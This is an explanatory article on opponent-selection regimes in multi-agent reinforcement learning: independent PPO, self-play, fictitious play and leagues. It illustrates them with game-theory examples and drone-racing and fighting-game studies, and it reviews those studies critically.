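# League training, fictitious self-play and independent learning for multi-agent control

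## Learning to act when opponents also learn

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They may be players in a card game, fighters in a video game or drones on a racetrack. Each agent pursues its own reward, and its actions change the situation the others face. Whoever trains such an agent must choose which opponents it trains against, a choice that does not arise when an agent learns alone. The rule for choosing these opponents is called the training regime.

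### From one learner to several

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes its environment at each time step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Modern systems use a neural network as the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum of rewards. Researchers usually save copies of the weights periodically. These copies, called checkpoints, can serve as opponents long after the current policy has changed.

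Many multi-agent experiments use the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent first plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action in the batch the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation, and then makes the better actions more likely. A large shift is risky, because the batch holds evidence only about behaviour close to the old policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes

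$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. At the common setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not improve the objective further. The objective does not refer to opponents, so researchers can compare training regimes by keeping PPO fixed and changing only who the agent plays against.

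The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. All agents act at the same time step, the next state depends on all their actions together, and each agent $i$ receives its own reward $r_{i,t}$. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, formulate drone racing this way. Writing $\pi_i$ for the agent's own policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else, the return that agent $i$ tries to maximize is

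$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over the episodes that all the policies produce together, but agent $i$ controls only $\pi_i$. Suppose two drones reach a narrow gate at the same moment. If the other drone always brakes, the best policy is to fly straight through. If the other drone never brakes, the best policy is to yield. "The best racing policy" has no meaning until somebody specifies the rest of the field.

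The same dependence causes trouble during learning. From the point of view of agent $i$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after its action $a_i$ is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The physics $P$ never changes. If the opponents' policies are also fixed, $P_i$ is constant and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm applies, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. If the opponents are learning, $P_i$ changes with every update they make. The environment is then non-stationary, so experience from earlier in training reflects policies the opponents no longer use, and many algorithms lose their guarantee of convergence.

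One could try to avoid dependence on particular opponents by maximizing the return over all possible ones. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) take this as the ideal in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, but note that nobody can compute it outside toy problems. It is also a slightly odd ideal, since most possible policies are nonsensical. In practice, researchers pick a much smaller set of opponents and hope that it represents the rest well enough.

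### Best responses, equilibria and cycles

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for judging the result. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that earns the most against it:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own policy. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

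| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best response is paper. It averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round, while rock averages zero and scissors −0.1. If the opponent shifts ten percentage points from rock to scissors, the best response becomes rock. All three replies average zero only when the opponent plays each option a third of the time, and the game's only equilibrium is for both players to do this.

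The game is also intransitive, because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, yet scissors loses to rock. In a transitive game, beating a stronger policy implies beating every weaker one, so a learner that keeps defeating its latest opponent is improving. In an intransitive game, the learner may instead cycle through the same strategies, which is the best-known weakness of training only against a copy of the current policy. Most real contests probably mix the two. A drone that cannot get through the gates loses to everyone, but among competent racers an aggressive style may beat a cautious one and lose to a third style that the cautious one beats.

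Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can push an equilibrium policy's average result below the value of the game. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, defines it as the value a best-responding opponent obtains against the policy, minus the value that opponent would get at equilibrium. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the 40-30-30 mixture has 0.1 and the uniform mixture has 0. The duality gap is the sum of the exploitability of both players' policies, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a distance to equilibrium.

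Racing is different because it is general-sum, meaning the players' rewards need not cancel out. In the reward function of Geles and colleagues, each drone earns a small bonus for its current rank. This part is purely competitive, since one drone's gain in rank is another's loss. But each drone also earns reward for progress toward its next gate, and a collision between two drones penalizes both and usually ends the race for both. Both therefore benefit from avoiding a collision, though each does better if the other gives way.

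The theory is much weaker for general-sum games. Nash proved in 1950 that they too have an equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete, and Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems in that class. There may also be several equilibria. Murphy's example is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other football. Going to either one together is an equilibrium. Similarly, when two drones meet at a gate, "left goes first" and "right goes first" can each be an equilibrium, and drones trained under different conventions may crash even if each learned its own well. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium policies from different solutions still earn the value of the game when they meet. Geles and colleagues add that with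 more than two players, even in poker, playing an equilibrium policy no longer limits how much a player can lose to the others.

### One loop, different opponents

The regimes look less alike in the literature than they are. Hernandez and colleagues describe self-play methods as one loop around the ordinary learning algorithm, with a pool of policies (they call it a menagerie), a probability distribution for drawing opponents from the pool, and a rule for what enters and leaves it:

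1. Draw opponents from the pool.
2. Play one or more episodes against them.
3. Update the learning policy from its own experience, for example with PPO.
4. Decide whether to add a copy of the updated policy to the pool and whether to discard old members, then start again.

Lanctot and colleagues make the same point more compactly by describing each method as a probability distribution over opponents' policies, ordered from oldest to newest, with the one now in training last. Independent learning puts all the probability on the last policy. Iterated best response puts it all on the one before, so each new policy trains against its immediate predecessor. Fictitious play, the game-theoretic procedure of best-responding to the average of past play, spreads it evenly over all but the last.

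| Regime | Opponents in training | Frozen? | Policy kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Other agents training in the same episodes | No | One for each agent |
| Pure self-play | The current copy of the same policy | No, the copy changes with each update | The latest policy |
| Fictitious self-play | The average of the opponent's past play | No, but the average moves slowly | The learned average policy |
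| Checkpoint self-play | Sampled past checkpoints | Yes | The latest policy |
| League training | Past checkpoints plus other policies, fixed in advance or trained to expose weaknesses | Yes, during each match | The latest main policy |

The framework of Hernandez and colleagues requires every member of the pool to be derived from the policy being trained. A league does not have this requirement, so it can contain behaviour that the learner would never have produced by itself.

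Freezing the opponents removes only part of the non-stationarity. Hernandez and colleagues observe that each fixed combination of checkpoints is a stationary problem, but the mixture of problems shifts when the pool grows. With frozen opponents, however, the shift follows a schedule that the researcher chose, and old problems keep coming back.

The choice of opponents matters even when everything else stays the same. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, compares training against the current policy, past checkpoints and one deterministic scripted player. Training against the current policy worked best, and training against checkpoints was slightly worse. The study's explanation is that the current policy stays close to the learner's level and keeps exposing mistakes that still matter, whereas old checkpoints dilute that signal.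 It leaves open whether the extra diversity of checkpoints would help over longer training, so the result may reflect the small training budget as well as the choice of opponents.

### Strength, robustness and safety

"Better" can mean at least three things for a policy that shares its environment with others, and experimenters measure them differently.

Strength is how often the policy wins against some reference group. The raw measure is the win rate. To place many policies on one scale, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. If players A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

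$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}},$$

and after each match A's rating moves by $k(w - p_A)$, where $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and $k$ sets the step size. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of matches. The rating is only as informative as the group behind it. Take three policies that beat each other in a circle, each winning every match against one rival and losing every match to the other. All three end up with about the same Elo, and the formula predicts an even match for every pair, which is wrong for every pair. A full table of win rates between all policies would show the circle, at the price of a number of matches that grows with the square of the number of policies.

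A weak reference group also hides differences. *Syllabus* (2024), which presents a software library for training curricula, compares three opponent-sampling rules in a laser-tag game: the current policy, uniformly drawn past policies, and past policies weighted by win rate. The results were indistinguishable against a fixed random opponent. The paper suggests that longer training might have separated them, but a random opponent is also a poor test of differences between the rules.

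Robustness is how well a policy performs against opponents it did not train with. In cross-play, researchers test the policy against others from different training runs or regimes. This reveals policies that work only with familiar partners, but it covers only the opponents available. In a harsher test, researchers freeze the policy and train a new agent, called an exploiter, to beat it. The exploiter's final win rate is an estimate of the policy's exploitability. In a symmetric game without draws, a policy at equilibrium scores about 0.5, not 0, because even a perfect opponent can only break even. The estimate is a lower bound because the exploiter may have trained too briefly or too badly to find the policy's weaknesses.

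A highly rated agent can still be easy to exploit. Li and colleagues trained agents for the game *Street Fighter* under several regimes, with separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. Their best league-trained agents reached Elo ratings of 1682 (left) and 1503 (right), against 1082 and 1164 for independent PPO. By the formula above, the left-hand league agent should beat the right-hand independent one about 95% of the time. Yet exploiters beat the league agents in 94% of matches on either side, and the independent agents in 96% (left) and 91% (right). Given spreads of up to five points over three repetitions, the league agents were not clearly harder to exploit. Their higher ratings are compatible with this result because a rating averages over the opponents in the group, while an exploiter needs to find only one weakness.

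Physical safety has to be measured separately from winning, because a collision on a real track destroys hardware even if the policy was ahead. Researchers either count collisions or measure race completion, the fraction of the race flown before a collision ends it. Geles and colleagues use races of three laps and 21 gates, so a drone that crashes after seven gates scores 33%. Average completion doesn't show how often drones crash, since an average of 90% could mean that one race in ten ends before the first gate or that every race ends two gates short of the finish. Completion also depends on the opponents, because a drone that flies safely still scores lower if another drone hits it.

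Geles and colleagues report both self-evaluation, in which a policy races against identical copies of itself, and races in mixed fields. Their single-agent policies, which learned to fly fast laps without observing opponents, won the largest share of mixed races but also crashed the most. When four copies of such a policy started together, they chose the same racing line and collided at the first gate with 85% probability. A team that cares only about winning might still prefer these policies. Conversely, a drone that hangs back at every gate would finish nearly all its races but rarely win.

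Exploitability does not measure safety in a general-sum game. A best-responding racer maximizes its own return, so it will usually avoid crashes, which lower its return too. A policy that holds up well against this racer may do badly against an attacker rewarded for causing collisions. An exploiter's success rate in a race is therefore meaningful only if its reward is specified.

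## Training several independent learners together

The most direct way to give a policy opponents is to train them at the same time. In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This requires no store of checkpoints or rule for sampling from it, and the opponents improve as the learner does. But each agent meets only the few others that train beside it, so it may learn strategies that work only against them.

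### One iteration of independent PPO

Take two drones that learn to race each other. Each has two neural networks: an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which predicts the sum of future rewards from the current situation. One iteration of independent PPO has five steps:

1. The two actors fly a batch of races together. At each time step both drones choose an action, and the simulator moves them both.
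2. Each drone records its own observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability its actor gave to each action.
3. Each drone compares its critic's predictions with the rewards that followed. This gives an advantage estimate for every action in its record.
4. Each drone updates its own actor and critic from its own record.
5. Both drones discard the batch and start new races with the updated actors.

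LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, index every term of the PPO objective by agent. The probability ratio comes from the agent's own actor and the advantage from its own critic. Neither drone's objective includes the other's weights, so the two updates in step 4 can run in either order or in parallel.

Each drone's updates make the environment non-stationary for the others. Clipping does not help much, since it limits only an agent's own policy update. In a four-drone race with a clipping parameter of $\epsilon = 0.2$, each of a drone's three opponents can make some action 20% more likely without leaving its clipping interval. The probability that all three take those actions together then rises by a factor of $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$.

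Lu and Yan (2020), in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an early use of independent PPO by Bansal and colleagues, who trained agents in a physics simulator. They gave the agents a dense reward for basic movement and phased it out during training, leaving the competitive reward. They also had agents sometimes play against older versions of their opponent, which made training more stable and was a step toward checkpoint self-play.

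Independent PPO often works in practice despite its weak theoretical footing. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested it on cooperative tasks from the video game *StarCraft*. With little tuning, it matched or outperformed leading methods that learn one value function for the whole team. The paper suggests that independent PPO may be robust to some kinds of non-stationarity. However, the agents were teammates, so they had no reason to exploit each other's mistakes.

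### Separate networks or one shared network

Agents with the same observations and actions can also share a single network. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), sharing multiplies the training batch by the number of matching agents, which makes training shorter and more stable, but it also makes the agents behave identically, which is a drawback when they must coordinate in complex ways. A common remedy is to add an identifying number to each agent's observation, so that one network can learn a different role for each number.

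"Identically" here means that the agents follow the same rule. Two drones that share a network still act differently when they are in different places, because their observations differ. In a competitive game, a network shared by all players always trains against a current copy of itself, which is pure self-play even if the code treats each drone as a separate agent. Independent learning in the stricter sense requires separate networks.

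LeRoy and Kolb compared separate and shared networks in a cooperative game in which two observers spot moving targets for two drones to chase. The team averaged a reward of 125 with four separate networks, and −4 when the drones shared one network and the observers shared another. They suggest that teammates that share a network easily develop idiosyncratic habits. But the shared networks scored below zero throughout training, so they may simply have failed to learn the task.

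### Conventions that strangers do not share

Suppose that early in training, drone 1 happens to enter the first gate slightly to the left of drone 2. The two collide less often when drone 1 stays left and drone 2 stays right, so both drones' updates strengthen the difference. After many iterations they fly compatible paths, although nobody assigned them sides. The opposite arrangement would have worked equally well, and which one they learned depended on the random numbers at the start of training.

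The pair is then at an equilibrium, so further training does not push either drone to change its strategy. Problems arise when Drone 1 faces a new opponent on the left side of that gate, because its network has rarely trained against opponents there.

In simulated four-drone races, Geles and colleagues observed that drones from the same training run settled into complementary racing lines and avoided each other almost perfectly, but when each policy raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the same tendency in multi-agent learning generally, where agents that train together often arrive at arbitrary conventions that work only within their group.

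### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues devised a measurement of this effect, called joint policy correlation. For a two-player game, they run the same training procedure $D$ times and change only the random seed. Run $d$ produces a pair of policies, $\pi_1^d$ for player 1 and $\pi_2^d$ for player 2. They then let every player 1 meet every player 2, and enter the average total reward of each pairing in a $D \times D$ matrix. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and all other entries are pairs of strangers. If $\bar{D}$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the mean of the rest, the average proportional loss is

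$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

Here is an invented example with three training runs of a two-drone race. Each entry is the pair's average race completion in percent.

| | Drone 2, run A | Drone 2, run B | Drone 2, run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, run A | 96 | 52 | 93 |
| Drone 1, run B | 53 | 94 | 55 |
| Drone 1, run C | 91 | 55 | 95 |

The diagonal averages 95 and the other six entries average 66.5, so $R_- = 28.5/95 = 0.30$. Agents from runs A and C work together with little loss, as they would if drone 1 had learned to keep left in both runs. Agents from run B do badly with those from either A or C, as if drone 1 had learned the opposite in run B. Agents from different runs lose about 3% when their conventions match and about 43% when they don't, so the 30% average doesn't describe any actual pairing.

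Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to small grid-world games in which each agent sees only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the target back to a starting position. In "gathering", the agents collect apples, and in "pathfind", each earns a reward once both have reached their destinations.

| Game and map | Trained together ($\bar{D}$) | Strangers ($\bar{O}$) | Reported loss |
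|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two means for small3 give 60.7%, so the paper's table contains a small error.) The loss in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw less of it at once. Gathering and pathfind showed almost no loss, presumably because an agent can play them well whatever the other one does. Conventions are therefore a risk where agents must respond to each other, as in a race through narrow gates. When Lanctot and colleagues instead trained agents against mixtures of policies, using a variant of policy-space response oracles, the loss fell to 5.5% on small2 and 15.0% on small4.

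These agents learned with the Reactor algorithm, and Lanctot and colleagues saw similar effects with DQN, so the problem is not specific to PPO. A tag gives the shooter a point and takes none from the target, so the lower totals mean that strangers tagged each other less often. It is impossible to tell from the totals which of the two played worse, and some strangers may have been harder to hit.

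Adding up the players' rewards also makes no sense in a zero-sum game, where the total is always zero. The general version of the measure uses a separate table for each player. It needs much more computation as players are added. With four players and five training runs, there are $5^4 = 625$ possible line-ups, and only five of them consist of agents that all trained together. Lanctot and colleagues suggest evaluating only a sample of the rest.

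A low loss does not prove robustness either. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play between runs of one training method from cross-play between different methods. Joint policy correlation covers only runs of the same method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends such tests as an easy proxy for cooperation with humans, because agents that cannot cooperate with another run of their own method are unlikely to cooperate with humans. Agents that pass may still fail with outsiders, because all runs of a method may share a weakness that only an outsider exposes. Joint policy correlation also keeps every policy in its own role, whereas the self-evaluation of Geles and colleagues puts one policy in all four starting positions. A drone that always yields to a particular partner then meets three others that yield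 in the same way.

LeRoy and Kolb offer some evidence that independent learners do not depend on the teammates they trained with. In their observer-and-drone game, they replaced one member of the team in each test episode with an agent trained by a different algorithm. The independent PPO team averaged 129 with the replacement, no worse than the 125 it averaged without one. A method that rotated teammates during training averaged 175 with the replacement but needed three times as many training steps in total. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent PPO learned the game itself, and argue that a constantly changing teammate prevents agents from settling into fixed habits.

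The evidence for this is thin. The standard deviations, 154 and 180, are larger than the averages, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the methods. The game may also resemble gathering more than laser tag, because an observer that spots targets is useful to almost any drone. The argument about changing teammates is also incomplete, because two learners can develop a shared convention even while both keep changing. The laser-tag agents of Lanctot and colleagues also trained with partners that kept changing, and they lost up to 72% with strangers.

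### What theory promises

A different question is whether independent learners settle down at all. The game of matching pennies shows why they might not. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 2 wins a point from player 1 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. At equilibrium both play heads half the time. Write the players' probabilities of heads as $\tfrac{1}{2} + x$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} + y$. Player 2's average payoff is then $4xy$. If both players repeatedly take a small gradient step of size $\eta$ in their own favour, the updates are

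$$x \leftarrow x - 4\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 4\eta x.$$

Substituting these into $x^2 + y^2$, the squared distance from equilibrium, shows that each step multiplies it by $1 + 16\eta^2$. Even with exact gradients, the players circle the equilibrium and move farther from it until their probabilities reach 0 or 1.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) proved in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that making one player learn much more slowly than the other restores a guarantee. In matching pennies, suppose the slow player leans towards heads. The fast player soon exploits this, which pushes the slow player back. If the slow player overshoots, the fast player switches sides and pushes it back again. The slow player's probability of choosing heads ends up hovering around one half, while the fast player keeps swinging between extremes.

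The theorem extends this idea to two-player zero-sum games with many states. Let $\pi_1^{(k)}$ be the slow player's policy in episode $k$, and let $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be what it loses on average to an opponent playing $\pi_2$. For any chosen error $\varepsilon$, suitable learning rates ensure that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1^{(k)}, \pi_2)\right] - \min_{\pi_1}\max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

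The left side is the slow player's exploitability, averaged over training. The number of episodes $N$ grows only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, the size of the game and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. The slow player's learning rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\varepsilon^{6}$. Leaving constants aside, for an error of 0.1 the slow player's learning rate is about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize these exponents and expect that better ones exist.

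The guarantee covers only the slow player, so obtaining good policies for both sides takes a second run with the roles reversed. It holds on average over training, not for the final policy, which is the one an engineer would normally deploy. The players must agree beforehand which of them will be slow. The proof also assumes that each policy is a table with an entry for every state and action, and that both players see the complete state. It does not cover neural networks, PPO's clipped objective or games with more than two players.

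Racing is a general-sum game. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a result by Mazumdar and colleagues (2020) that independent policy gradients can fail to converge in general-sum games even when they start close to an equilibrium. Training racing drones with independent PPO therefore relies on experiments rather than on a convergence theorem.

### Two drones racing for the lead

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) report the most detailed such experiment in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They trained two 32-gram quadrotors to race each other in simulation and then flew the policies on real drones without further training. Each drone observes its own velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and its opponent's relative position and velocity. It outputs a thrust and three rotation rates.

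The training method is independent PPO with separate actors and critics, but each critic receives the states of both drones, so the learners are less isolated than in the basic scheme. The critics are needed only during training, because only the actor runs on the finished drone. The training code averages the two drones' objectives, but the networks share no weights, so each actor learns only from its own drone's objective. Training ran in 10,240 parallel simulated environments, according to Loquercio in *Mastering the Art of the Game*, an article by NCSA, the supercomputing centre that provided the hardware.

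The reward is sparse. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind its opponent, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race, 0.1 for lesser contact, and a small amount for abrupt rotations. It earns nothing for flying fast or for getting closer to a gate, which most earlier work rewarded at every time step. A drone also loses nothing when its opponent crashes.

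Pasumarti and colleagues compared four training set-ups, which vary the reward and the presence of a competitor:

| | Trains alone | Trains with a second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward for progress | Dense single-agent | Dense multi-agent, with an added reward for overtaking |
| Sparse reward for gates and laps | Sparse single-agent | Sparse multi-agent |

They trained and tested on two tracks, each with and without obstacles. When flying alone without obstacles, the dense single-agent policy completed at least 98% of its three-lap runs and was faster than the sparse one. With obstacles, it never finished a lap, because the way around an obstacle first leads away from the next gate, and the progress reward penalizes that. The sparse single-agent policy completed 98% of its runs on the simpler obstacle track but 0% on the harder one.

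For the main comparison, each pair of policies flew 50 simulated races on each track. The first drone to complete three laps won, and a race in which both drones crashed was a draw. The sparse multi-agent policy won 91.17% on average, which fits 547 wins in 600 races against the other three policies.

That average depends heavily on the choice of tracks. In five of the twelve pairings it covers, the opponent was a policy that fails on that track no matter who else is flying. The obstacle-free lemniscate, a figure-eight track, is a harder test. There the sparse multi-agent policy won all 50 races against the dense single-agent policy, but only 62% against the sparse single-agent policy and 66% against the dense multi-agent one. Pasumarti and colleagues say that in many of the races it did not win, the opponent flew into its drone or behaved erratically, in ways it had not encountered in training.

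Only the policy trained with both a sparse reward and a learning opponent worked on all four tracks. The dense multi-agent policy also trained against a learning opponent, but it often did worse than the dense policy that trained alone. The sparse single-agent policy could not finish the harder obstacle track.

The training curves rose less smoothly than those of a single agent. Over three training runs, the two drones alternated in earning the higher reward. Both may have been improving steadily, or their strategies may have been cycling, much as they do in matching pennies. The reward is not enough to distinguish these cases, because each drone's score depends on how good the other is at that moment.

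Some of the learned behaviour was clearly tactical. On the harder track, the policy averaged 5.9 m/s against an active opponent but slowed to 5.3 m/s once the opponent had crashed and could no longer compete for the remaining rewards. In one physical race, the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward encourages such moves, which matters if safety is also a goal.

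On real hardware, the competitive policy's average speed on the lemniscate differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for the dense single-agent policy. The competitive policy also crashed less often per attempted lap. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the better transfer to competition with sparse rewards. However, the two policies differ both in their rewards and in whether they trained against an opponent, so the comparison doesn't show which difference improved transfer. Loquercio told NCSA that the team is still investigating why the effect occurs.

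Each pairing also flew three physical races on the lemniscate. The sparse multi-agent policy did better than the dense single-agent policy in their direct races, but the two finished with the same average win rate because the sparse multi-agent policy drew all three of its races against the dense multi-agent policy, which had transferred badly and lost consistently to the other opponents. In two of these draws, the sparse multi-agent policy crashed while clearly ahead, and in the third, both drones rushed into the central gate together at the start. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the weak drone's behaviour put the sparse multi-agent policy in situations its training had not covered. They expect that more randomization in training and adaptation during flight would help, but did not test either.

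Three races are too few to estimate a win rate with any precision. Even three wins out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true win probability of only 29%, while the 62% from 50 simulated races corresponds to a range of roughly 48% to 74%. The draws are more informative because they can be compared with a simulated figure. If the 66% win rate against the dense multi-agent policy had carried over to hardware, three races without a win would occur only about 4% of the time, so something probably changed between simulation and reality. Whatever the exact rate, the crashes show that a poor opponent can cause a policy that is beating it to crash.

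The study does not compare independent learning with self-play or a league. Both of its multi-agent set-ups train two learners together, so it cannot show whether training against past checkpoints or a wider range of opponents would have prevented the three draws. Pasumarti and colleagues also did not race drones from different training runs against each other. Their three runs would have been enough for a small joint policy correlation matrix, and without one it is unclear how much the policy's skill depends on the partner it trained with.

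## Training against the current copy of oneself

In pure self-play, one network controls every player. Hernandez and colleagues call this naive self-play and trace the idea to a checkers program from over half a century ago, in which both sides evaluated positions with the same function and updated it together. TD-Gammon later reached expert level at backgammon in a similar way.

PPO needs little adjustment to train a policy against current copies of itself. Four drones fly a batch of races, each running the same policy on its own observations. The algorithm pools their experience, makes one update and gives all four drones the new weights. A race of 1,000 time steps therefore provides 4,000 steps of experience. If three of the drones flew frozen policies, the race would provide only 1,000, because PPO needs data from the policy it is updating.

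Training against the current copy also helps by keeping the opponent at the learner's level, as the card-game study suggested. A beginner that races champions loses whatever it does, so the results barely separate its good actions from its bad ones. The drawback is that a policy's win rate against its own copy stays at 50%, so it can't be used to measure progress.

### Six steps of rock-paper-scissors

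A learner that only has to beat its latest version can go in circles. Suppose it starts by always playing rock, and at each step switches to the best response to its current policy. With the payoffs given earlier for rock-paper-scissors, six steps look like this:

| Step | Current policy | Best response, which replaces it | Wins–draws–losses against all earlier policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1–0–0 |
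| 2 | Paper | Scissors | 1–0–1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 1–1–1 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | 2–1–1 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 2–1–2 |
| 6 | Scissors | Rock | 2–2–2 |

After three steps the learner is back at rock. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every round, but from step 2 onwards it also loses every round to the policy two steps earlier. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout, the maximum for this game, though a researcher who checked only the results against the predecessor would see steady progress.

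This loss of earlier abilities is called forgetting. The learner can beat scissors at step 3 but loses to it at step 4. Training doesn't prevent this because no opponent plays scissors by then.

In practice, self-play takes small gradient steps instead of jumping to a best response, but it can still cycle. Hernandez and colleagues trained PPO agents under several self-play rules in a simple environment and observed the policies cycling throughout training.

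The cycles may do little harm in practice. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) compares agents that trained against their latest copy, their best copy so far or a random past copy. When these agents played each other, win rates stayed between 43% and 57% in the board game Gomoku and within one point of 50% in RoboSumo, a wrestling match between simulated robots. So training against the latest copy was not a large disadvantage in these matches, though head-to-head results do not measure exploitability.

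### Separating skill from style

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because it has no skill to learn. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any game of the kind they study splits into a transitive part, where a single rating decides who wins, and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(i,j)$ be the average payoff of policy $i$ against policy $j$. Then

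$$\phi(i,j) = f(i) - f(j) + c(i,j), \qquad \sum_j c(i,j) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The rating $f(i)$ is policy $i$'s average payoff against the whole set of policies. The remainder $c(i,j)$ is the part of the payoff specific to the matchup between $i$ and $j$, and whatever a policy gains from it against some opponents, it loses against others.

Take an invented example with a novice racer and three competent ones. The payoff is the row racer's win rate minus its loss rate.

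| | Novice | Aggressive | Cautious | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Aggressive | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Patient | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The three competent racers each average 0.2 and the novice averages −0.6. The difference of 0.8 explains every result against the novice but none of the results among the other three, which are purely cyclic. A learner that starts as the novice and only tries to beat its latest version will become competent, and it won't return to novice play because every competent racer beats the novice. After that, it may go from aggressive to patient to cautious and back to aggressive.

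Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that self-play suits transitive games and that cyclic games need more elaborate methods. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real zero-sum games on a spectrum between purely transitive and purely cyclic, and *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that gradient-based learners often stagnate in the cyclic part of a game.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argues that in many games the two parts combine to form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies that beat each other in cycles. Cycling is greatest at medium skill and shrinks towards the highest skill levels, where few strategies remain that a strong rival cannot beat. The paper includes tic-tac-toe, chess, Go, *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* in this class, and excludes many textbook games.

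The shape affects how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose all policies fall into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. If a learner finds a policy that beats every member of one layer, that policy must come from a higher layer. A policy from the same layer would have to beat itself, and one from a lower layer would lose.

Training against a population that contains a whole layer guarantees progress, provided the learner can beat all of the population's members. Pure self-play has a population of one. In the racing example, a learner that trains only against the aggressive racer can meet its objective by becoming the patient racer, which is no better overall. If it has to beat all three competent racers at once, it must find a better strategy than any of theirs.

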